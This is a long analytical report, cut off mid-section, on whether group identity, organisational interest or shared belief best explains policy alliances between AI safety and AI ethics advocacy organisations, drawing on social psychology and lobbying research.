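# Policy coalitions between AI safety and AI ethics advocates, and whether group identity explains them

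## The two camps and the ways they act together

AI safety and AI ethics are two communities of researchers and campaigners who want governments to put limits on artificial intelligence but disagree about what makes it dangerous. The AI safety camp is mainly concerned with catastrophic or existential risk from advanced AI, such as a system that escapes human control or helps somebody build a biological weapon. The AI ethics camp is mainly concerned with present harm from AI, such as discrimination, surveillance, exploitation and concentrated corporate power. Organisations from both camps have backed some of the same laws, although journalists and many participants have described the two as hostile tribes.

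### What each camp works on

The two camps have different origins. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the safety tradition to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more capable than people could end humanity. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money and effort do the most good, made this risk a moral priority. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, then turned the concern into engineering questions, such as how to stop a system from gaming its reward. Ethics research grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. When a system fails, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to look for an old inequality that the system has absorbed and repeats at scale.

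The difference shows in what they publish. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,555 papers from the two fields. Racial disparity, facial recognition and the lack of recourse against automated decisions came up almost only in ethics papers, while catastrophic risk, backdoor attacks and self-improving agents came up almost only in safety papers. But both fields worried about opaque models, malicious use and weak governance, which are all problems legislators can act on.

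Three organisations are standard examples of the safety camp. The Center for AI Safety describes itself in *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI* as a San Francisco nonprofit that does research, trains researchers and advocates safety standards. It also wrote a 2023 statement on extinction risk that more than 700 researchers and public figures signed. The Future of Life Institute says in *Our mission* that it aims to steer technology away from "extreme large-scale risks", and it also works on nuclear war and military AI. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) started at Oxford in 2018 and mainly studies the threats that general-purpose systems pose to security.

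The AI Now Institute, founded in 2017, is probably the ethics camp's best-known policy organisation. It opposes commercial surveillance, the consolidation of power in a few companies and the lack of public accountability, and it takes no corporate money. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru set up the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) after leaving Google. DAIR holds that AI is not inevitable and that research should centre the people the technology affects most. Data & Society, in New York, studies the social effects of automation and data collection. AlgorithmWatch, in Berlin, investigates automated decisions by public bodies and companies.

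The two camps' concerns overlap. An organisation's main concern determines its camp, but it can have others. GovAI supports research on inequality, privacy and unemployment because it considers the remedies for many AI risks intertwined. The Future of Life Institute counts the concentration of power among the dangers it opposes. AI Now employs a senior adviser on safety and security.

### How the press came to describe a feud

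In August 2022, Piper (2022) told a general audience in Vox's *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* that the factions are deeply divided and "sometimes stridently dislike each other". The quoted line also appears in Genetic Literacy Project's *What future dangers might artificial intelligence introduce* (2022). Piper was fairer to both groups than the headline implies, noting that they often worked on similar problems and quoting Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who conceded that some people in long-term AI policy ignored or minimised immediate harms.

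That November Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist who had just started working on safety at OpenAI, gave a talk in Texas. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) reports that only months earlier Aaronson had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing, and that he had since learned that the two communities "despise each other".

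The idea of two rival camps took firmer hold in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and prominent ethics researchers publicly attacked the letter. Semafor published *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) within days. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* offered a guide to "rival factions" but warned that the subgroups were fairly fluid. In May, the ethicist Wendell Wallach lamented in Fortune's *Silicon Valley is knowingly violating ethical AI principles* (2023) that natural allies were fighting bitterly, and he feared that companies would find a divided field easier to dismiss. In September, Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) described three factions instead of two.

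Journalists learned some of this vocabulary directly from people with ties to the camps. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* is a write-up of a talk for incoming AI journalists. In it, Justen disclosed working for a journalism centre that receives money from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of safety work. The funding is no reason to think the guide is wrong, but the word "tribes" in a news report is weak evidence of tribal behaviour, since the reporter may have learned the word before meeting the people it describes.

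Emily Bender, a linguist and a leading critic of claims about machine intelligence, rejected the picture for a different reason. In a July 2023 essay excerpted by OODA Loop, Bender called talk of a "schism" ahistorical. The word implies a group that was once united. The same passage is not conciliatory, as it contrasts fears "inspired by fantasies" with work on actual harms.

In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) collected the two sides' grievances against each other. Ethics advocates object that the safety camp draws on a narrow, privileged group and has more money and better access to government. They also object that talk of extinction flatters the companies building AI and draws attention away from people the technology already harms. Safety advocates reply that their critics dismiss loss of control without a sound argument, and often with ridicule.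 These grievances reflect an underlying factual disagreement about how likely it is that anyone will build an AI system that people cannot control. Still, Bristow and colleagues judged that traditional and social media overstate the conflict, and found the two sides supporting many of the same policy proposals.

In counts of research papers, the two camps appear more separate than hostile. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 conference papers by keyword and mapped who had written with whom. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one category of author, though about half of the authors with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score how far each paper in their own collection engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two; 95.4% did little of either. Only 32 papers set out to discredit the other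 side, and ethics papers were over four times as likely to do so as safety papers. The 95.4% figure may overstate the separation, because a paper on image classifiers, for example, may have no reason to mention the dispute. Researchers who never co-author papers with each other can also work for organisations that lobby jointly.

The public argument continued in September 2026. In The Intercept, *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) restated the ethics camp's oldest complaint, and the AI Now Institute promoted a commentary by one of its scientists on the "bad science of AI doomerism". The same month, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), published by NPR, presented the field as a range of competing voices rather than two opposing sides.

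### Organisations that are hard to place

Several of the most active groups in AI policy fit neither camp well. A high-school student founded Encode in 2020, as Encode Justice, to fight algorithmic bias in criminal justice, and the group has since taken up catastrophic risk. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, has funded years of work on algorithmic harm, but it also has a stake in open-source AI, which some safety proposals would restrict. The Center for AI and Digital Policy in Washington works on human rights and the rule of law, which seems to place it in the ethics camp, but in March 2023 it asked the US Federal Trade Commission to halt further commercial releases of OpenAI's GPT models, a demand similar to the pause letter's.

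Common Cause and the Economic Security Project are hard to place in either camp because AI is not their main focus. Common Cause has campaigned on elections and money in politics since 1970. The Economic Security Project works for guaranteed income and against monopoly. Both are concerned about concentrated power, so their positions are closer to the ethics camp's, although neither group came out of that camp.

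The same goes for many more civil rights, consumer and labour groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, Consumer Reports and the trade union federation AFL-CIO. Commentators often count them with the ethics camp because they work on present harms such as biased hiring software, deceptive products and workplace surveillance. Most of these groups are decades older than the quarrel, and many took no part in it. A safety organisation's alliance with a trade union may therefore be weak evidence that it can work with the people who attacked the pause letter.

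Any count of alliances between the camps depends on how each organisation is classified. Suppose a letter is signed by the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute, Encode, Common Cause, the Economic Security Project and five unions. Under a strict classification, two signatories are safety organisations, none are ethics organisations and eight are neither, so the letter shows no alliance between the camps. Under a generous one, Encode counts as a safety organisation and the remaining seven count as ethics organisations, so the letter shows a broad alliance of three and seven. A count should therefore include both figures and name the organisations whose classification changes.

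A second mistake is circular classification. If an analyst puts Encode in the safety camp because it supported a bill on catastrophic risk, then its support for that bill can never count as support from outside the camp. Analysts have to classify an organisation by the main concern it stated before the episode in question. A group whose concerns have changed, as Encode's have, may belong to different camps in different years.

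### From co-sponsorship to opposition

In this report, a policy coalition is two or more organisations openly acting together for or against a specific measure. Organisations can also relate to one another's measures in weaker ways, which can be ranked by how much contact and commitment each requires.

Co-sponsoring a bill is the strongest form of joint action. In California, outside organisations can sponsor legislation, as legislators can. A sponsoring organisation helps draft the text, finds a legislator to carry it, lines up witnesses and negotiates amendments. Two groups that do this together have to keep agreeing on wording and strategy for months, and each takes some of the blame if the bill goes wrong.

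Another way the camps act together is the joint sign-on letter, a public letter that organisations or individuals join by adding their names. The signatories accept one text and are publicly associated with one another. Signing takes far less effort than sponsorship, often just an email and a director's approval, and the organiser can keep the text narrow enough to avoid every point of dispute. Bristow and colleagues give a letter asking for legal protection for independent testers of AI systems as one example of such bridge-building. It also matters whether organisations or individuals sign, because a researcher who signs as an individual does not commit an employer, even when the employer's name appears alongside.

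Registering support separately is weaker still. An organisation writes its own letter to a committee or publishes its own statement, and its name is then listed beside groups it may never have spoken to. This is evidence that the groups want the same measure, but not that they have formed a coalition. Some organisations also take intermediate positions, such as "support if amended", and counting these as plain support exaggerates agreement.

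Silence is the fourth, and the easiest to misread. An organisation may stay off a letter because it disagrees, dislikes the other signatories, has nobody free to read the text, or was never asked. American charities also face legal limits on how much they may lobby. Unless a source reports that an organisation was invited and refused, its absence doesn't show which of these reasons applies.

At the bottom is opposition, where an organisation from one camp works openly against a measure that the other promotes. (Two organisations that fight the same bill side by side are a coalition like any other.)

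### The claim of shared support

A member of the safety camp has stated the puzzle most clearly. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, a newsletter article apparently from 2024, argues that technology companies outspend both camps and gain from their bickering. It cites a finding by Corporate Europe Observatory, a lobbying watchdog, that two-thirds of the meetings members of the European Parliament held on AI in 2023 were with industry and trade associations. The article adds that both camps often support actual proposals when they come up, and gives as examples the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, and the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023.

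If that is right, the two camps held each other in contempt while supporting the same measures, even in the months when press coverage was most intense. But Transformer names no organisation that supported either measure and cites no letter. Both measures were also long and covered a mix of issues. The order told developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and told federal agencies to act against algorithmic discrimination, so each camp could support the part it cared about. The order also didn't need a coalition in Congress, because a president can sign one alone. "Support of both communities" might therefore describe anything from joint drafting to two press releases written independently. Whether group loyalty, organisational interest or shared belief best explains that support depends a good deal on which of these it was.

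These are the episodes that can settle what kind of support it was:

- April 2021 to December 2023: the negotiation of the EU AI Act, especially the duties on general-purpose AI, the EU's term for models or systems usable for many tasks.
- March and May 2023: the Future of Life Institute's pause letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk.
- 2024: California's SB 1047, a frontier AI bill, meaning one that places duties on the developers of the most capable models.
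- 2025: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two further frontier AI bills.
- From May 2025: the attempts in Washington at preemption, a federal rule that overrides or blocks state law on the same subject.

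## The identity account and the alliances it predicts

According to the identity account, people ally with some groups and avoid others partly because of the group they belong to, not only because of the policies they want. That would explain why AI safety and AI ethics advocates have spent years attacking each other even though both want governments to restrain many of the same companies. The account draws on a well-replicated finding in social psychology that people favour their own group even when the group is meaningless, and even when favouring it leaves the group worse off than it could have been.

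### Tajfel's schoolboys

In 1970 Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist at the University of Bristol, tested 64 schoolboys aged 14 and 15, in groups of eight. The boys came from the same school and already knew one another, according to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*. Each boy estimated how many dots appeared on a screen. The experimenters then told him privately that he tended to overestimate or underestimate, but they had chosen his label at random. Age of the Sage also describes a second experiment, in which 48 boys chose between paintings and were then told they belonged to a "Klee" or a "Kandinsky" group, again at random.

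Each boy then worked through a booklet of choices about how to divide money between two other boys, whom he knew only by a code number and a group label. He could not give himself anything. The groups had no history, never met as groups and had nothing to quarrel over.

Lumen Learning, a publisher of open course materials, illustrates the result with a boy who gives 8 points to a member of his own group and 3 to a member of the other, although he could have given each 13. His own side gets 5 fewer points than it could have, but finishes 5 ahead. In their 1971 paper, Tajfel, Billig and Bundy reported that the size of the joint total made no significant difference to how the boys divided real money. Their own group's profit mattered, but the clearest influence was the wish to make the gap between the groups as large as possible. In *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, the chapter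 that turned these results into social identity theory, Tajfel and Turner (1979) noted that fairness also influenced the choices.

Tajfel and Turner define social identity as the part of a person's self-image that comes from the groups the person feels part of. People want to think well of themselves, so they want their groups to compare well with others. An older theory held that groups fight because they want the same scarce things. Tajfel and Turner accepted that this often happens, but they argued that groups also compete for standing, even when nothing scarce is at stake, as long as there is a rival worth comparing themselves with.

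They say it occurs only under three conditions. Members must feel that they belong to the group, not just be put in it by others. The situation must allow a comparison on something both groups value, and the other group must seem relevant for comparison. The more comparable the groups are, the stronger the pressure to stand apart.

That last point makes the theory promising for AI policy. Both camps claim to protect the public from a dangerous technology, and both address the same officials and journalists, so each is a much closer comparison for the other than a chip manufacturer would be. The identity account can therefore explain why some of the angriest responses to the pause letter came from other people who wanted AI companies restrained. It also suggests that the policy equivalent of the 8 and 3 points would be a camp giving up part of a law it wants so that it doesn't have to share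 the credit or the platform with the other camp.

The evidence that similarity breeds rivalry is mixed. Turner had 144 students discuss an issue in groups of three and then rate their own group's work against another's. On some measures, students showed more bias against a group from a similar field of study, but this depended on whether they believed the difference in ability between the fields was settled. In research papers on AI, closeness seems to bring out both attacks and joint work. Of the 32 papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed as attempts to discredit the other field, 12 dealt with how machines learn what people want, a topic on which the two fields meet directly. So did 15 of the 59 papers that tried hardest to combine the fields, but only about a tenth of the papers that ignored the dispute.

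The schoolboys are also an imperfect stand-in for advocates. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychologists present their field, objects that the experiments strip away merit, need, reciprocity and earlier contact, which people normally consider when they divide money. Advocates can consider all of these, including long records of what the other side has said about them. Tajfel and Turner had already answered a related worry, that the boys merely did what they thought the experimenters wanted. Very few participants guessed the hypothesis, and those who did didn't consistently act on it.

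*Minimal Group Effect*, a textbook chapter by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, reports a 2025 study that found favouritism towards people's own group in all 20 countries tested, though its strength varied. In other experiments, favouritism increased when people were reminded of loyalty or competition, or told that they had chosen their group, and decreased when they were reminded of equality. Advocates choose their camps and spend much of their time among people who remind them why, so the effect could well be stronger among them than in the laboratory.

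Two further findings weaken the step from favouritism to hostility. The psychologist Marilynn Brewer, in *Ingroup Love or Outgroup Hate*, questioned the assumption that people who favour their own group must also dislike others. An ethics organisation may prefer to work with its friends without being hostile to the Center for AI Safety. Hartstone and Augoustinos (1995), in *The minimal group paradigm*, found no significant bias when they sorted people into three groups instead of two. AI policy has at least three sides if the companies are included, so a laboratory result about two groups may not apply to it.

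### Who counts as "us", and who counts as an expert

In the 1980s Turner and several colleagues extended the theory to explain when people think of themselves as members of a group. Their self-categorisation theory starts from the fact that everyone belongs to many groups. A researcher at DAIR may also be a computer scientist, a parent and a critic of large companies. Which of these matters at a given moment depends partly on who else is in the room. To express this, Turner divided the average difference between the members of a possible group and everyone else present by the average difference among the members. The higher this ratio, the more readily people see the members as a group.

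Suppose two safety campaigners score 7 and 8 on a ten-point scale of how much regulation they want, and two ethics campaigners score 8 and 9. The average difference between the camps is 1 point, the same as the difference within each camp, so the ratio of the two is 1 and the camps hardly stand out. If an industry lobbyist who scores 1 joins them, the four campaigners differ from the lobbyist by 7 points on average and from one another by 1. The ratio is then 7, and "people who want regulation" becomes the obvious group. The same four people may split into two camps again if the conversation turns to whether AI could escape human control.

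Once people identify with a group, they see their own side as more uniform than it is and treat outsiders as interchangeable. This affects coalitions because people blame the whole outside group for what some of its members did. An ethics organisation that resented the pause letter might avoid working with a safety organisation that had nothing to do with the letter.

To explain why the camps argue so much about credentials, the identity account borrows the concept of "boundary work" from sociology. Thomas Gieryn introduced the term in 1983 to describe how scientists distinguish science from what they consider non-science. One of his cases was John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who wanted more public support for research. Tyndall described science as practical and tested against facts when his rivals were clergymen, but as pure inquiry that didn't need a practical use when they were engineers.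 He drew the boundary differently for each rival, but both contests were over credibility, meaning whom the public should believe and fund.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh apply the idea to AI, pointing to arguments over who does "real" safety or "serious" ethics, which conferences confer status and which problems deserve funding. When an ethics researcher calls fears of runaway AI science fiction, or a safety researcher calls ethics work non-technical, the disagreement is partly about who should advise governments. Signing a joint letter means treating the other signatories as credible voices on the subject, which an organisation may not want to do even if it agrees with every line.

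Boundary work is nevertheless ambiguous evidence for the identity account, because the scientists Gieryn studied had material reasons to draw their boundaries where they did. A researcher who disputes the other camp's expertise may be defending a self-image or a grant, and often will be defending both.

### How one larger group can form

The identity account so far predicts separation, but the psychologists Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio showed how the same theory could predict cooperation. Their common in-group identity model holds that hostility falls when members of two groups come to see themselves as belonging to one larger group. People still favour their own group, but they now count the former outsiders as part of it.

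In an experiment that Gaertner, Dovidio and two colleagues published in 1989, students first worked in separate groups of three. The researchers then brought two groups together and used seating and group names to make the six people feel like one group, two groups or six individuals. The students who felt like one group rated the former outsiders more highly. Those who felt like individuals also showed less bias, but mainly because they rated their own former teammates lower. Gaertner and Dovidio later allowed for a dual identity, in which people keep their old group identity while also belonging to the new group, as players from rival clubs do in a national team.

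In AI policy, a coalition could form this way if members of both camps began to call themselves by the same new name. One possible example is "pro-human", a label some AI campaigners have adopted.

With this addition, though, the identity account can explain almost anything. It can attribute conflict to the camps seeing themselves as two groups, and cooperation to their seeing themselves as one. An analyst who infers a shared identity from the cooperation can't then use it to explain the cooperation. The analyst needs separate evidence of that identity, such as a name, a regular meeting or a habit of speaking as "we", and it should predate the cooperation. A common opponent isn't enough, because the other accounts also predict that one will bring people together.

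Stated this strictly, the account predicts that organisations that still regard one another as outsiders, and that share no name, won't work closely together on a bill merely because both want it. It also predicts that they won't regularly change partners from one bill to the next while their group loyalties stay the same. Dual identity makes the account harder to refute, since two camps can keep their old names and still share a new one, but there must be evidence of the new identity besides the alliance itself.

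### The evidence for identity in the AI dispute

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas made the most direct claim that the conflict is about identity. In the first version of their essay, *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (December 2023), they wrote that the reaction to the pause letter had revealed a "nascent, identity-based conflict". By September 2024 they had rewritten the passage to say "an apparent conflict". They gave no reason for the change, so it isn't clear that they were retracting the claim.

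Much of what Bristow and colleagues collected looks like group behaviour. They had heard of safety researchers who attended ethics conferences and pressed people there on why they dismissed the risk of rogue AI. Such questioning may be normal in the safety community, but the ethics community experienced it as an interrogation. Ethics researchers coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements and philosophies, including transhumanism and effective altruism, and some of them used it to reject the safety camp's whole agenda. Critics replied that the term lumped together distinct ideas. Bristow and colleagues also urged people to say openly when they agree with the other side, because members of a camp may each wrongly believe that they are the only one who does. That advice makes sense only if agreement carries some social penalty. The paper's acknowledgements also suggest group pressure, since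 they leave out the names of everyone who commented on the draft, citing the sensitivity of the topic.

But Bristow and colleagues chose these examples, and the material is informal. The conference abstract of *Views on AI Aren’t Binary — They’re Plural* describes the sources for the stereotypes and grievances as mainly press articles, personal blogs and social media posts. Several references were withheld to protect individuals, so readers cannot check them. The paper also did not measure identification, which Tajfel and Turner made a condition of the whole process. A survey could ask researchers whether they see themselves as members of a camp, and test whether those who do are less willing to work with the other camp. Without such data, the paper mostly documents how people in each camp describe the other. Many of the grievances also rest on the disagreement about uncontrollable AI, which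 is a difference of belief.

In a co-authorship study by Roytburg and Miller, over 80% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. They used keywords and a language model to select papers from 102,329 presented at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and labelled each author by the mix of safety and ethics keywords in that author's papers. They concluded that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, and they still call for "unifying" the two fields in the title of the version they published in July 2026.

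The 80% figure is less striking than it sounds, because two people who write a paper together get their labels partly from that paper. Co-authors will therefore tend to have the same label whatever they feel about the other camp. One of the study's significance tests compares the real network with versions in which the labels are shuffled at random. Shuffling also removes this built-in similarity, so the real network would look more divided than the shuffled ones even if nobody cared about camps.

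The labels cover a wide range of topics. The safety keywords include "prompt injection" and "explainability", and the ethics keywords include "copyright" and "AI in healthcare". An engineer who defends chatbots against malicious instructions and somebody who studies bias in hospital software may never have heard of the feud. They have different training, attend different conferences and apply to different funders, so they would rarely write papers together even if they liked each other.

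Roytburg and Miller also measured how often a chain of at most five co-authorships connects two authors. Such a chain connected 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, below the 21.5% expected by chance, which supports some separation. But it connected only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors, against 23.6% of pairs of safety authors. Ethics authors were therefore slightly less connected to one another than to safety authors. This may only reflect the denser network on the safety side, but it hardly suggests that ethics researchers form a closed group. To separate the effect of identity from that of topic, a study would have to compare people who work on the same problem with the same methods but belong to different camps.

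*Measuring the Machine* (2026) accepts that financial interests and competition contribute to the divide but calls blaming them alone simplistic. That is reasonable, but beliefs as well as identity could explain the rest.

### The word "safety"

If identity shapes alliances, it should affect the names people are willing to work under. The clearest test so far is an argument over the word "safety". In mid-November 2023, about two weeks after President Biden's executive order and the British government's AI Safety Summit, Data & Society's policy director published *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023). Chen argued that those who care about AI's real-world harms "should resist the broad political banner" of "safety".

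Chen started from other scholars' suggestion that AI safety might be a community more than a concept, and described that community as well funded, well connected and partly made up of ideologues who think only they can save humanity. Vice President Kamala Harris had just tried to broaden "safety" to include present harms. Chen thought this was smart politics but a bad bargain, because governments would offer audits, standards and reporting rules in the name of safety without addressing the surveillance and the weakening of workers that make AI profitable.

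Chen's main evidence was historical and drew on Naomi Murakawa, a political scientist who has studied how the Truman administration addressed racial violence in the 1940s. The administration promised Black Americans a right to safety from "lawless" violence. In Murakawa's account, this made lawful violence look legitimate, and reformers ended up modernising police procedure instead of limiting what the police could do, while the prison system grew.

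On balance, Chen's reasons for distrusting the word "safety" look strategic, with some group feeling in how Chen put them. The description of the safety community is boundary work, and a reader who belongs to that community would not feel invited to collaborate. But the historical argument doesn't depend on who the safety advocates are. The people who called for safety in the Truman years were trying to advance racial equality, and using the word still did damage, so Chen would have a reason to distrust it even if every effective altruist left AI policy. Chen also did not ask anybody to oppose the executive order or refuse a joint letter, and acknowledged that many groups had welcomed the order's provisions on housing, work and education. The case for identity would be stronger if Chen, or an organisation with similar views, rejected a measure because it had "safety" in the title, even though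 it contained the structural remedies they wanted.

Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, instead described "safety" as a boundary object, a term from the sociology of science for something several communities can use together without agreeing on exactly what it means. A boundary object does nearly the opposite of boundary work, despite the similar name. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights used "safety" to mean protection from harms including discrimination. California's SB 1047 used it to mean preventing mass casualties and very large financial losses. A system could meet one standard and fail the other. Biden's executive order used the word to cover civil rights, jobs and biological weapons.

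Wang had reservations about this, because a loose word can also serve people neither camp would choose as partners. Wang's example was national security officials who present competition with China as a safety matter. Wang wanted the word's meaning to stay open to challenge, and cited Harris, who asked whether an abusive partner's deepfakes are not "existential" for the woman they threaten. Wang and Chen both worry about who gets to define safety, but Wang wants to contest the definition and Chen would rather use another term.

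Their disagreement also bears on the common in-group model. A boundary object lets people cooperate while they remain in separate groups. Two organisations can both ask for "AI safety" in a letter to a senator, yet mean different things by it and not feel they are on the same team. In such a letter, "safety" names what the organisations want rather than who they are, so it is not the kind of shared identity that Gaertner and Dovidio describe. An alliance under that word would be weak support for the identity account unless both camps had also begun to call themselves safety advocates. Chen's essay suggests that at least some in the ethics camp would not.

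### What the identity account predicts

The identity account makes four predictions about the record of letters and bills. All four concern what organisations do, because any account is compatible with angry posts by individuals.

1. **Organisations will refuse to sign with the other camp even when they agree with the text.** This is the closest parallel to Tajfel's boys, who gave up a larger sum to stay ahead. It is also hard to observe, because the evidence has to be an invitation that somebody turned down, preferably with a reason that concerns the company and not the content.

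2. **The camps will publish rival texts with nearly identical demands.** If pressure to stand apart grows with similarity, two organisations that want the same law should still prefer separate letters, each in its own vocabulary and with its own experts. The demands have to match in substance. One letter that asks for licences for large models and another that asks for a ban on facial recognition are different proposals, and a single letter covering both would have been odd.

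3. **Partners will stay the same whatever the measure.** Loyalty to a group shouldn't depend on whether this month's bill deals with biological weapons or hiring software. Ethics organisations should mostly sign with other ethics organisations, and safety organisations with other safety organisations, on both kinds of bill. If an organisation changes its partners each time the subject changes, group membership is probably not what guides it.

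4. **The camps will cooperate only under a new shared label.** The label has to describe the people, it has to be in use before the alliance, and both sides have to accept it. Cooperation should also be warmer and last longer where the label has caught on. A joint campaign in which each organisation keeps its old name and its old opinion of the others, and goes home when the vote is over, would be a failure for this prediction.

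## The interest and belief accounts and the alliances they predict

According to the interest account, organisations form alliances when the benefits to their own goals outweigh the drawbacks any alliance can have, such as lost staff time and donor goodwill. According to the belief account, they form alliances when they agree about what the problem is and what policy should do about it. Political scientists developed both accounts long before anyone lobbied on advanced AI, and either could explain why two organisations that insult each other in public support the same bill.

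### What an organisation gains and loses by joining

Hojnacki (1997), in *Interest groups' decisions to join alliances or work alone*, modelled a group as weighing how much an alliance would improve its chances over lobbying alone against its wish to keep a distinct identity. Hojnacki tested the model on groups' actual decisions and interviewed their representatives. Joining rarely seemed worthwhile when a group had a narrow interest in the issue and its potential allies had little to contribute. It seemed much more worthwhile when the alliance included an organisation that others considered pivotal, when the organised opposition was strong, or when the group represented "expressive" interests, roughly a cause rather than its members' incomes. Most AI advocacy organisations represent causes, and their opponents include some of the world's richest companies, so Hojnacki's results suggest they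 should be fairly willing to join alliances.

An ally can bring reach, credibility and a share of the work. A safety organisation that knows how developers test their models but has no members in a legislator's district might ally with a trade union that has members there but perhaps nobody who can read a safety evaluation. *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions* (Heaney and Leifeld, 2017) lists the loss of autonomy and the public-relations risk of entering a controversy as drawbacks of joining a coalition. A joint text also has to leave out whatever the other signatories won't accept, which may be the point an organisation's donors fund it to make.

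Hojnacki's "distinct identity" works more like a brand than like the group identity in the identity account. Donors, journalists and legislators need to know what one group offers that another doesn't. A brand needs most protection from the organisations that resemble it most, which gives a way to tell the two accounts apart. Two safety organisations that apply to the same foundation have more reason to distinguish themselves from each other than a safety organisation and a civil rights group with different funders do. If concern for a distinct profile keeps organisations from signing joint letters, it should therefore separate groups within a camp at least as often as it separates the camps.

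Joining a coalition can also take very little effort. Heaney and Leifeld write that a group that joins lends its name, and some members do nothing more. They credit Hojnacki's later work and Hula's *Lobbying Together* (2000) with showing that some members lead while others take specialised or peripheral roles, depending on how much they care about the issue and how participation would affect their reputation. A letter with forty logos may be the work of three organisations, and the other 37 names are weak evidence of who is willing to work with whom.

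Heaney and Leifeld interviewed congressional staff and representatives of interest groups and coalitions in American health policy to learn which coalitions get real effort from their members. They found that groups contributed more to coalitions whose members had ties to both political parties. They argue that politicians take notice when groups that usually disagree have settled their differences. The study shows an association, which could also arise if coalitions that already look likely to win attract both members with ties to each party and more effort. If their argument applies to AI policy, a letter signed by both the safety and ethics camps would be more useful to each camp the better known their feud is, so public hostility would give them a reason to cooperate.

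A wider body of research gives the interest account fairly good support. Pritoni, Bitonti and Montalbano (2025), in *Lobbying coalitions and their determinants*, reviewed 80 articles and examined 16 that tested why individual groups join coalitions. Of the 77 hypotheses in those articles, 57 held up. Both the identity and belief accounts predict that politically close groups are more likely to ally, and this held in 7 of 11 tests. Hypotheses about the issue, such as how much conflict or public attention it attracts, held in 6 of 7. The hypothesis that third-party brokers help bring groups together held in all three tests. Groups also form what the literature calls "strange bedfellows" coalitions when an alliance is useful enough.

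These totals are a rough guide, since they give large and small studies the same weight. They also combine support for opposite claims. Weaker groups were more likely to join coalitions in 11 of the 12 tests of one claim, and stronger groups were more likely to join in 5 of the 7 tests of the other. Pritoni and colleagues suggest that a group may need a minimum level of resources before it can join. A two-person ethics nonprofit, for example, might want to join a coalition but not have the time.

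The best evidence on American states, where much of AI policy has been made, comes from a survey of more than 2,000 lobbyists across all 50 states. Newmark and Nownes (2025), in *Interest Group Coalitions in the States*, found that most coalitions had ten members or fewer and that nearly every kind of group used them. Powerful opposition was the best predictor of how many coalitions a group joined. Groups joined more often to get a proposal adopted than to block one. Lobbyists said they joined because coalitions help them win, although Pritoni and colleagues describe the research on whether they do as contradictory.

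### Bootleggers, Baptists and traded support

Allies can support the same law for different reasons. The economist Bruce Yandle made this point in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), an article he wrote while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition agency. His example is a law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support it because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers support it because it shuts their legal competitors for a day. The law also suits regulators because it is easy to administer.

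Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle added that such alliances depend on the details of a rule. Bootleggers would not support a ban on Sunday drinking, because they want less competition but just as much drinking. Yandle's main example was the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required costly scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, even one that burned clean coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the requirement. So did interests tied to high-sulphur eastern coal, because it removed much of the advantage of cleaner western coal. In the 1990s, protecting the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers and raised the price of timber. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but its quarterly profit rose 81% to $86.6 million.

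Yandle's cases show that such alliances exist but not how common they are, because he picked ones that fit. The two AI camps also don't match the two roles, because both are Baptists. The bootlegger, if there is one, would be a large AI developer that can afford a licence its smaller rivals cannot. A safety organisation might support licensing to prevent a catastrophe, while an ethics organisation opposes it because it would entrench the largest companies. They could disagree without disliking each other, because the dispute would be about who profits from the rule. An exemption for small firms might end the dispute.

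Organisations can also trade support across issues, even when they disagree or don't care about each other's issues. Political scientists call this logrolling. Suppose a safety organisation values a reporting rule for frontier developers at 10 and would lose 2, in staff time and reputation, by campaigning for a rule on hiring software. An ethics organisation values the hiring rule at 10 and would lose 2 by campaigning for the reporting rule. If each rule needs both organisations' support to pass, each organisation gains 8 by trading support and nothing by working alone.

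This trade requires trust, because if the reporting rule passes first, the safety organisation can skip the second campaign and keep the full 10. Groups that have worked together before may rely on each other's word, but two camps with a history of public attacks probably can't. They can instead put both rules into one bill, so that the rules pass or fail together. The interest account therefore predicts that trades between hostile partners will be visible in the text of legislation.

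### Alliances of belief

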